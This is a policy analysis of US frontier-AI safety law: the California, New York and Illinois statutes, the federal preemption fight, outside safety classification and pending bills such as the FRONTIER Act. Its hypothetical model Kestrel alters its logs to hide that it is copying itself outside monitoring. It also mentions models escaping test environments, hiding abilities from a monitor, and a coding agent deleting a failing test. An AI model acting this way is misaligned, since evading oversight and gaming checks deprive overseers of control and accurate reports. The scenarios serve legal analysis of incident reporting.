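- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the law and can write rules requiring more reports. California's emergency office has no such general power.
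- A large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its offices, major owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.
- The law has no whistleblower section.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement. This makes the statement a little like a license, but the law gives the office no express power to reject one because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company of this size could easily pay.

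Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five state senators voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. The act combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, maximum fines and disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

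Most of the Illinois law applies from January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The California and New York laws have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois law. That section covers the developer's framework, release reports, internal-use summaries and redactions, and the truth of its safety statements. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline or respected whistleblowers' rights, because those duties are in other sections.

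The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether its model, Kestrel, can help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if Kestrel scores above 60 percent. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and added safeguards if they were needed. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether 60 percent is too high, rerun the test or assign Kestrel a safety level. A company could therefore pass the audit with weak commitments, provided it kept them.

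The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises without copying them or taking notes. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

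Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the developer keep its redactions. The law does not clearly entitle officials to an unredacted copy, although another section exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

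The industry also needs people who can do this work. The delay until 2028 gives it about a year and a half to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California may help by enrolling AI auditors under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill would also set minimum standards for audits that state laws require. Newsom also signed SB 813, which concerns independent organizations that would assess the safety of AI models.

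### Who sets the thresholds

State laws define which companies they cover and what counts as a catastrophic risk, but they let each developer decide when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses, but they don't have to be strict or match its competitors'.

A developer can also lower its standards. Suppose Kestrel's developer removes a safeguard from its framework on June 1 and launches the model on June 10. The developer has until July 1 to publish the change and its reasons, so customers could use Kestrel for three weeks before seeing the new framework. The release report must summarize the steps the developer took under the framework, but it might not make clear that the developer had removed a safeguard.

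None of the three laws gives the state a right to test a model before release. Officials also cannot use them to demand a copy of Kestrel, order a new test or make the developer wait for approval. If a developer promises outside testing in its framework, it must keep that promise, but it can choose the testers. An attorney general who suspects a violation could seek the developer's existing records.

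### One incident under three laws

Suppose Kestrel is already on sale in all three states and its developer has revenue of more than $500 million. At 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers discover that a copy of Kestrel used for internal research has altered its activity logs to hide that it was copying itself to machines outside the company's monitoring system. Nobody had set this up as a test, and nobody is hurt. The engineers conclude that this shows a materially higher risk of Kestrel escaping human control in a catastrophic way, so it is a critical safety incident of the fourth kind.

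| Who must get a report | Deadline | When the public could see something |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. Pacific | Anonymized annual report, from January 2028 |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. Pacific | Anonymized annual report, by January 2029 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 | Anonymized annual report, around January 2028 |

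All three states ask for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. They also exempt incident reports from public records requests, so the public would learn nothing in March unless the developer or an official disclosed it. Even the annual reports might not reveal that the model was Kestrel.

If the hidden copies had reached a hospital's network and put patients in immediate danger, the developer would have to warn an appropriate authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. The laws do not specify which authority, so a company would benefit from deciding in advance whom to call. Sending the ordinary state reports as well would be safest.

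The deadlines could also start earlier. Suppose the engineers had strong evidence of the incident by 10 a.m. on Friday, February 26, and finished confirming it at 10 a.m. on Monday. The New York and Illinois reports would be due at that same time on Monday, because those states count from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery.

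If the developer missed all three deadlines and had no earlier violations, the maximum fines would be:

3 × $1 million = $3 million

That is 0.6 percent of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a large developer. For a company with billions in revenue, damage to its reputation would probably matter more, but only if the public found out.

### Results and gaps since January 2026

If Kestrel broke into another company's computers during a security test but did not deceive its developer or injure anyone, none of the three laws would clearly require a report unless the property damage was catastrophic.

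*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. If a reporting law misses most such incidents, officials get little warning of a more serious one.

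Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary is due at the start of 2027. No public tally of frameworks exists either, because developers publish them on their own websites instead of filing them with the state. As of December 6, no lawsuit by the attorney general to enforce SB 53 appears to be public. That could mean developers are complying, or that nobody has checked closely.

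*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. The report recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies the frameworks' level of detail as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. So far, the checking is the weaker part of the arrangement because SB 53 gives officials documents to review without providing them with inspectors.

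Newsom responded to the incidents in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

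Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's AI safety recommendations are still only proposals, but if legislators adopt them, California will have express powers over testing and release that no federal statute now provides.

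### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI by adding a moratorium to President Trump's main spending package, as Government Technology reported. The Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to bring the lawsuits and calls for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws.

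The executive order cannot displace SB 53 by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, state law must give way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. Agency rules can also override state law if Congress has given the agency that authority. An executive order without such authority does not bind California's attorney general or release Kestrel's developer from its duties under the law.

The Supreme Court applied this principle to a state in *Medellín v. Texas*, holding that President George W. Bush's memorandum could not set aside Texas's limits on repeat appeals by prisoners. Bush relied on an international court's judgment, and the administration has nothing comparable for AI.

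The Justice Department therefore needs a legal objection that does not depend on the order. It could argue that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute, but Congress has not passed one on frontier safety reports. A developer can publish a framework in California and also take part in the federal review under Executive Order 14409. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it lets developers redact information for national security.

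The department could instead argue that the laws burden interstate trade too heavily. Courts can strike down a state law that favors local businesses or burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state. But these three laws treat local and outside developers alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Requiring companies to publish and report information is usually less burdensome than requiring farmers to rebuild their barns.

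The remaining objections to compelled disclosure are based on free speech, and they would also apply to a federal disclosure law. As of December 6, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three laws.

Withholding broadband money would put pressure on a state, but its AI law would stay in force. The state could also challenge the cut in court, because federal agencies can impose funding conditions only if Congress has authorized them. Legislators might still weaken the law to keep the money, even without a court ruling.

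Congress can override the state laws, and how far it does so would depend on the wording of the federal law. For example, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in September 2025, would bar states for five years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models. Another bill could set a federal minimum and let states add to it. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but that clause has no effect until such a federal law exists.

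Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced under Democratic majorities. WilmerHale expects a dramatic increase in state and federal AI legislation.

The states also provide a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it would then satisfy the state duty, though New York would still get copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal standard replace compliance with its whole law, but only if that standard also required comparable independent audits. No current federal rule appears to qualify.

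### One national rule or separate state laws

Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers release a model nationwide all at once. Kestrel's developer must now meet different deadlines, deal with several state offices and pay fees in two states. If many more states passed their own laws, the legal work would burden new companies most. Federal agencies also have classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that a state emergency office is unlikely to see.

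These costs are still modest for the three existing laws. A developer that sends every incident report within 72 hours meets all the ordinary deadlines, and much of the framework it writes for California will also serve New York and Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how to combine their compliance programs. Different state disclosure rules add paperwork but do not stop a developer from selling the same model everywhere.

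The argument for a national rule would be stronger if California adopted Newsom's recommendations. A shutdown order in California could cut off banks and power companies across the country from the model, including some that federal officials had just approved to receive it. Two states could also require incompatible safeguards. A national authority would be better placed to settle these conflicts over the product.

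Supporters of state action cite the lack of a federal law. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Springfield Business Journal. State laws can also affect people in other places, because anyone can read a framework published for California. Capitol News Illinois (2026) says the three laws effectively create a national standard.

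States can also correct their mistakes faster than Congress can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a law like SB 53 can work in a state whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but could soon become outdated if Congress adopted it. The group also wants a federal law to stop developers from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks and to let agencies set binding standards. Newsom has asked Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states can exceed.

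Congress could reduce paperwork without losing information by replacing the state laws with a federal statute that has equally strong reporting duties. But a moratorium on state laws with no federal duties would end the only standing legal requirement in the United States for frontier developers to report on catastrophic risk.

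## Whether any current authority lets an outside body assign a safety level

State laws can require a frontier developer to keep its safety promises, but the developer still decides how dangerous its own model is. External classification would let an outside body make that decision and give it legal consequences. No federal or state official appears to have this power over general-purpose models today, though several have parts of it.

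### What a power to classify contains

Any official can call a model "high-risk" in a speech. A full legal power to classify has five parts:

- an assigner, meaning an official or body other than the developer that decides the level;
- criteria, set by law, for choosing between levels;
- evidence, meaning a right to demand the records and tests that the decision requires;
- duties that follow from each level, such as stronger security or a ban on sale without approval;
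- an appeal to someone who can change the level.

If the body assigning the level cannot demand evidence, the developer can influence the result by choosing what to share. If the law sets no criteria, similar models may get different levels, and a judge has little basis for reviewing the decision. A right to appeal limits the power to assign levels rather than creating it, but a law without one would invite a constitutional due process challenge.

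### Two laws that contain all five parts

Congress created such a power over dangerous germs after the anthrax letters of 2001. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to keep a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and to review it at least every two years. In deciding what to list, the Secretary must consider how each one affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist.

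A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register, show a lawful purpose and submit the names of staff who have access to it, so that they can undergo a security check. Its safeguards must match the risk the agent poses. Federal inspectors can check compliance, and an organization that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000. If the Secretary refuses or revokes its registration, the laboratory can ask for a review and then go to court, but it cannot take an agent such as anthrax off the list by deciding that it handles the agent safely.

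The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*. Class I devices are subject only to general rules. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III devices generally need FDA approval before sale. Expert panels advise the FDA on classification, and a maker whose device is under review can see the panel's data and take part in its meetings. The FDA can change a device's class when new information appears, and a maker can petition for a lower one.

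According to the FDA, a new type of device starts in class III regardless of its risk. Its maker can request a lower class and propose controls, and the agency then has 120 days to decide. Under this default, the FDA gets its evidence without a subpoena, because a maker that withholds its data usually cannot sell the device. Under a similar rule for AI, Kestrel's developer would have to show before launch that the model belonged in a lower class.

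The FDA's device classes depend heavily on intended use, which suits a heart monitor better than a model that can write both poems and attack code. The FDA could already classify a product built on Kestrel and sold for diagnosing disease, but its decision would not cover Kestrel itself.

### The existing instruments compared

The table applies the five parts to the instruments officials can use now. The "duties" column lists what the law requires once someone has made the relevant finding or demand.

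| Instrument | Assigner | Criteria | Evidence | Duties | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 reports | None | None for safety levels | Records, answers and perhaps inspection | Answering only | Court, if the government enforces the demand |
| Agreements with the Commerce Department's AI institute | None | None published | What the developer shares | None | None |
| Designation under Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyber capability | Before release, what the developer shares | None | None |
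| White House request | None | None published | What the developer shares | None | None |
| Entry on the export control list | Commerce | Published technical description | What export enforcement requires | License for certain exports | Within Commerce; very narrow in court |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce | Risk of reaching certain foreign users or uses | What export enforcement requires | License for the exports named | Within Commerce if it denies a license; very narrow in court |
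| FTC investigation | None | Deceptive or unfair practices | Documents, answers and testimony | None beyond answering until a settlement or order | Commissioners, then court |
| Government contract | The buyer | Contract terms | Tests the developer accepts | Those in the contract | Contract claim |
| Priority order | None | Defense need | None | Serving the government first | Court |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Secretary of War | Risk to government systems | None from the designation itself | Exclusion from covered government work | Court |
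| Emergency economic powers | None | Foreign threat | Reports on foreign dealings | Limits on those dealings | Court |
| Section 708 agreement | Anyone the members choose | Agreed standards | What members agree to share | Those the members accept | As agreed |
| Congressional subpoena | None | None | Documents and testimony | Answering only | Court, if Congress seeks enforcement |
| California and New York laws | The developer | Its own thresholds | Required publications and reports | Following its own framework | Court, if the state sues |
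| Illinois audit | None | The developer's own framework and state duties | Materials the audit reasonably requires | Publishing a summary and redacted report | None specified |

Most of the officials with the best access to records have no power to assign a safety level. The NSA director and the Commerce Department can label or restrict a model, but they have weaker rights to the evidence they would need before its release.

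### The closest existing powers

The NSA director's designation seems closest to a safety level. The Federal Register text provides for a threshold and lets the director decide. A developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency decides using a classified benchmark that developers cannot see or contest. The Next Web reported that the threshold is also classified.

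This criticism applies better to models already on the market than to unreleased ones. The NSA can test a public model without its developer's help, but it needs the developer to supply an unreleased one. A designation creates no duty under the order, even if the developer did not want it. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and covers only cyber capability.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would still need the benchmark. This is a fair defense of the order, since Congress could more easily give legal force to a working test than invent one. However, a test of hacking provides little information about biological danger.

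Commerce's export control list comes closer to a binding classification. Commerce can publish an entry describing a technology and require a license to send anything that fits it to certain destinations. An exporter normally decides which entry covers its product, but it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official ruling. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce could in principle have classified Anthropic's models through such an entry, but considers that route unlikely because BIS had rescinded the entry for model weights.

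If Commerce wrote two entries, one for models that can find serious software flaws and another for models that can also exploit them unaided, it could require licenses for more destinations under the second. An outside body would then be assigning levels, but only for exports, so Kestrel's developer could still sell a model in the higher category to any American citizen without a license.

Illinois's auditors are financially independent of the developer and can see most of what they need, but they only check compliance and do not assign safety levels. A developer could promise in its framework to accept a level assigned by an outside evaluator. Because the three state laws require large developers to follow their frameworks, a state could then penalize the developer for ignoring the evaluator. But the developer could amend the framework to withdraw the promise, so the evaluator's authority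 would depend on the developer's continued consent.

Officials could also try to stretch two weapons statutes. The select agent law requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to prevent access to listed pathogens for use in terrorism. Read very broadly, it would let the Secretary regulate AI models that help people make those pathogens. Bullock and colleagues note that the department reads its power much more narrowly, and they expect that courts would reject a licensing system based on this law alone.

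The Atomic Energy Act restricts disclosure of certain information about nuclear weapons, even if a private person created it. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, as Mark and Scher recount. Officials might argue that a model able to explain a nuclear bomb's design contains restricted information. That argument would cover only nuclear secrets, so it would not support general safety levels. Bullock and colleagues considered the Act somewhat unlikely to be used for AI oversight without new legislation.

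### The argument that no agency has the power

Mark and Scher concluded that a system for approving model releases would need a new statute, much as Bullock and colleagues had concluded about licensing. Their reasoning also applies to safety levels if a high level would prevent or delay a release.

The argument relies on the major questions doctrine, which critics also raised against AI reporting under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency cited its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" as the basis for a plan to make power plants shift production from coal toward cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that the agency needed clearer authorization for a change of such economic and political importance.

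In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still consider how carefully an agency reasoned and whether its reading has been consistent.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would be a major question, and find no statute that clearly authorizes it. They note that NIST cannot penalize companies, and they read the DPA as a law for securing supplies. Aviation and medical regulators can control particular uses of AI but have no general authority over what a model can do.

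This is a strong argument against an agency that tried to license domestic releases. It is less certain against national security powers, because the justices disagree about how the major questions doctrine applies to those powers. *Loper Bright* would also help a developer less in challenging a Commerce Department export control decision, because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from that Act.

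The argument is weakest where a level leads only to more reporting. Suppose BIS wrote a rule that sorted models into two groups by computing power or tested ability and required more frequent reports on the more capable group. The rule might survive if Section 705 remained in force and BIS tied each question to national defense. Commerce would then assign levels with legal consequences, but it could not use them to stop a launch or require stronger safeguards.

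### What June 2026 changed

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no agency had authority to restrict customers' access to frontier models. Nine months later, the Commerce Department restricted access through export controls. Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that this kept two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days. Bullock and colleagues came closer to predicting it, as they expected new uses of export controls for AI oversight in the near future.

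The episode showed that the government could restrict a model in practice without a classification statute. The customer's lawsuit ended before a ruling, so the episode did not settle the legal question.

Commerce also never assigned Mythos 5 or Fable 5 a safety level. It cited an evaluation by its AI institute but published no threshold that the models had crossed. Transformer called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". That description fits the public record, though officials may have had a better explanation in private.

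With a published safety level, Anthropic would have had something specific to dispute and a known way to earn a lower level. Outsiders could also have asked why a competitor's model with similar abilities was not treated the same way. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate, and the next developer has no general standard to consult.

### Whether existing powers add up to classification

The strongest objection to Mark and Scher is that they look for the whole power in a single statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single government action created a licensing system but argues that together the actions did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, similarly describes the federal testing program as an involuntary approval system in practice.

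The NSA director could designate Kestrel, the Commerce institute could ask to test it, and BIS could demand records under Section 705. If the developer refused to delay its launch, Commerce could send an export control letter. The developer might see little difference between this and being denied a license.

A more aggressive administration could also try to control training. Bullock and colleagues describe how it might use Title I of the DPA to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, which they call an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used Title I priority orders to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict it.

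The combined powers still have serious gaps. No law makes an NSA designation a sufficient reason for an export restriction, so Commerce would have to justify its letter under its own statute. A developer that could identify its American users could keep serving them despite the restriction. Section 705 does not clearly require a developer to let officials run new tests, and nobody outside the developer has a general duty to assess dangers such as biological weapons or loss of human control.

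The powers also give a developer no permission to proceed that it can rely on. A class I medical device can be sold under known rules, but the government's "green light" for GPT-5.6 did not legally prevent Commerce from restricting the model the next day. A developer also cannot appeal for a lower safety level when no agency has formally assigned a level.

The Center for American Progress is right that officials can sometimes achieve the practical effect of a high safety level. This works when a model depends on foreign customers or its developer is unwilling to risk a dispute. But officials cannot reliably classify every frontier model and make each level binding in the United States.

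### When an agency and a developer disagree

Suppose Kestrel's developer has a policy with three safety levels and puts the model in level two. A week before the public launch, the Commerce institute finishes its tests and decides that Kestrel belongs in level three. Its staff found that Kestrel could break into a simulated power company's network and guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The developer thinks the tests exaggerate both abilities.

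On Monday the institute could send its findings to the developer and ask for a higher level or a delay, but the developer could refuse both. The institute could probably share the findings with other agencies, subject to its agreement and confidentiality law. If its superiors allowed it to publish, it could also warn customers without revealing trade secrets. A warning might hurt sales, but it would not change Kestrel's level.

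On Tuesday the NSA director could designate Kestrel because of the hacking result. The virus result would not count under the order, and the designation would not require the developer to do anything. White House officials could ask the developer to wait, as they asked OpenAI, but they could not lawfully enforce the request by threatening an unrelated penalty.

By Wednesday BIS could demand the developer's test records under Section 705, if that section was still in force. The records might not arrive before launch, especially if the developer contested the demand. The FTC could investigate if the developer had made safety claims that its own files contradicted. An honest disagreement between experts is not necessarily deception, and California's SB 53 excuses statements about catastrophic risk that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

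On Thursday, Commerce could send an "is informed" letter. The hacking result might support a restriction aimed at foreign military intelligence, while the virus result would fit better under export rules on biological weapons. Commerce would still have to connect the restriction to foreign users or weapons activities that those rules cover. The developer could open Kestrel to Americans if it had checked its customers' identities, but it might have to cancel Monday's launch if it could not separate American users from others.

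The Justice Department could ask a federal judge to stop the release of a dangerous AI model under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act. The Act prohibits knowingly helping a foreign state or organization develop biological weapons, and the government can sue to prevent a violation. Bullock and colleagues raise the possibility that releasing a dangerous model could count as help, but they know of no precedent for such a case.

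The institute's findings would be evidence that the developer knew about the danger. The government would still struggle to prove that the developer knowingly assisted a particular weapons program by selling a general-purpose model to the public. If it persuaded the judge, the court order, unlike Commerce's letter, could cover American customers.

If the judge refused and no other restriction applied, the developer could launch Kestrel on Monday at level two. If Commerce had sent its letter, the developer could apply for an export license and argue that the virus test was wrong. But it could not ask Commerce or a court to restore the model to level two, because that level exists only in the developer's own policy.

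## Writing a law that would grant the power

Congress could give an official the power to test, classify and delay frontier models, and several proposals from 2026 would grant parts of that power. None has become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on July 23, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed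 this year* (2026), but neither bill appears to have had a committee vote by December 6.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

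Two further proposals come from Anthropic. The company was circulating a draft bill privately until Politico published it on October 16. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined what looks like a stricter law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

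### Which body decides, and whom it covers

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license outside verifiers. Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, and could do so without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, and the Act does not mention a Senate vote. The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, would therefore hold both officials' powers.

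The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defense agency. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of experts. That agency would have to hire all its testers, whereas the Commerce Department already has some.

Published criteria and court review are more dependable ways to protect the regulator from political pressure than limiting the President's power to fire its head. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the single director of a powerful agency.

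The next choice is which developers to cover. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish release reports and report safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, register and hire an auditor each year.
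- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed verifier must assess it continuously.

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, which leaves a gap. Suppose Kestrel's developer has spent $12 billion in three years but earned only $40 million, because it keeps its best models for its own research. It would owe only the lowest tier's duties, and no verifier would examine it. Changing "both" to "either" would cover it, but the low revenue threshold would also bring in companies that spend little on AI, so using the spending test alone would be better.

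The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the office to consider advances in efficiency, but the office could not extend the rules to an equally dangerous model that those advances allowed someone to train with 10²⁵ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible, because Homeland Security would update the definitions every year. It would initially cover systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop and are run by companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year.

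Sanders and Casar would cover models by ability instead of cost. Their summary describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability. The choice between "match" and "exceed" could determine whether the ban covers only future systems or also products already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has traits the bill would ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, favors a federal AI agency and sees arguments for a pause, but his *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) opposes a permanent ban as going too far.

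### What the body may see

The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers the most access. A very large developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The government could read the verifier's full report and supporting materials and order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill gives officials no express right to test a model themselves.

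It also does not require the developer to wait for the verifier before launching a model. Regular reports are due at least every six months, so Kestrel could go on sale between two of them. If the verifier decided that a new ability had made its last report wrong, it would have seven days to say so, and the developer could launch during that time.

A drafter who wants pre-deployment access has to make it a condition of release, for example by barring deployment until 30 days after the developer gives the office a near-final version. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do this by requiring Energy Department testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Amodei's outline includes outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

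Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The statute should guarantee either group enough queries and computing time, neither of which the FRONTIER Act mentions.

### Who sets the level, and what follows from it

Neither House bill creates safety levels, so neither would supply all five parts of a power to classify. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. The verifier would then decide whether the developer's protections are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

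That test is hard to apply consistently. Suppose a verifier thinks Kestrel has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the verifier expects $5 billion in benefits, Kestrel passes. Another verifier might give extra weight to a disaster of that size and fail the same model. Levels based on tested abilities would avoid this problem. The statute could direct the Under Secretary to publish the levels, assign one to each model, and let the developer contest the assignment. A level-three model might then need stronger protection for its weights before anyone could sell the model.

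The bill also does not expressly require a developer to fix the problems an assessment finds. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix them, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the plan is adequate. The bill penalizes a developer that fails to file these documents or misrepresents facts in its follow-up report to the government. Future rules might require the fixes, because the bill calls for provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase could refer only to the verifiers. A drafter who wants to make the fixes binding should put that duty in the statute.

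### How long a hold lasts, and who reviews it

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | A general pause, then a need for federal approval |
| Length | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders | No limit in the bill | Until the new agency has rules; permanent for superintelligence |
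| Review within the government | Decision within 30 days of a hearing request | Decision within five days; silence counts as refusal | None described in the sponsors' summary |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days | None described in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum penalty for violations | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

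The AI Kill Switch Act would not help an official who finds a danger before launch. It covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Homeland Security could not act on a government test in which Kestrel hid its abilities from a monitor. A developer might even claim this exclusion after a model escaped from a test and hacked another company. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the model had left.

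Outside tests, the same bill covers any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this very broad definition includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. The order must be proportionate, but a tighter definition would be a better safeguard.

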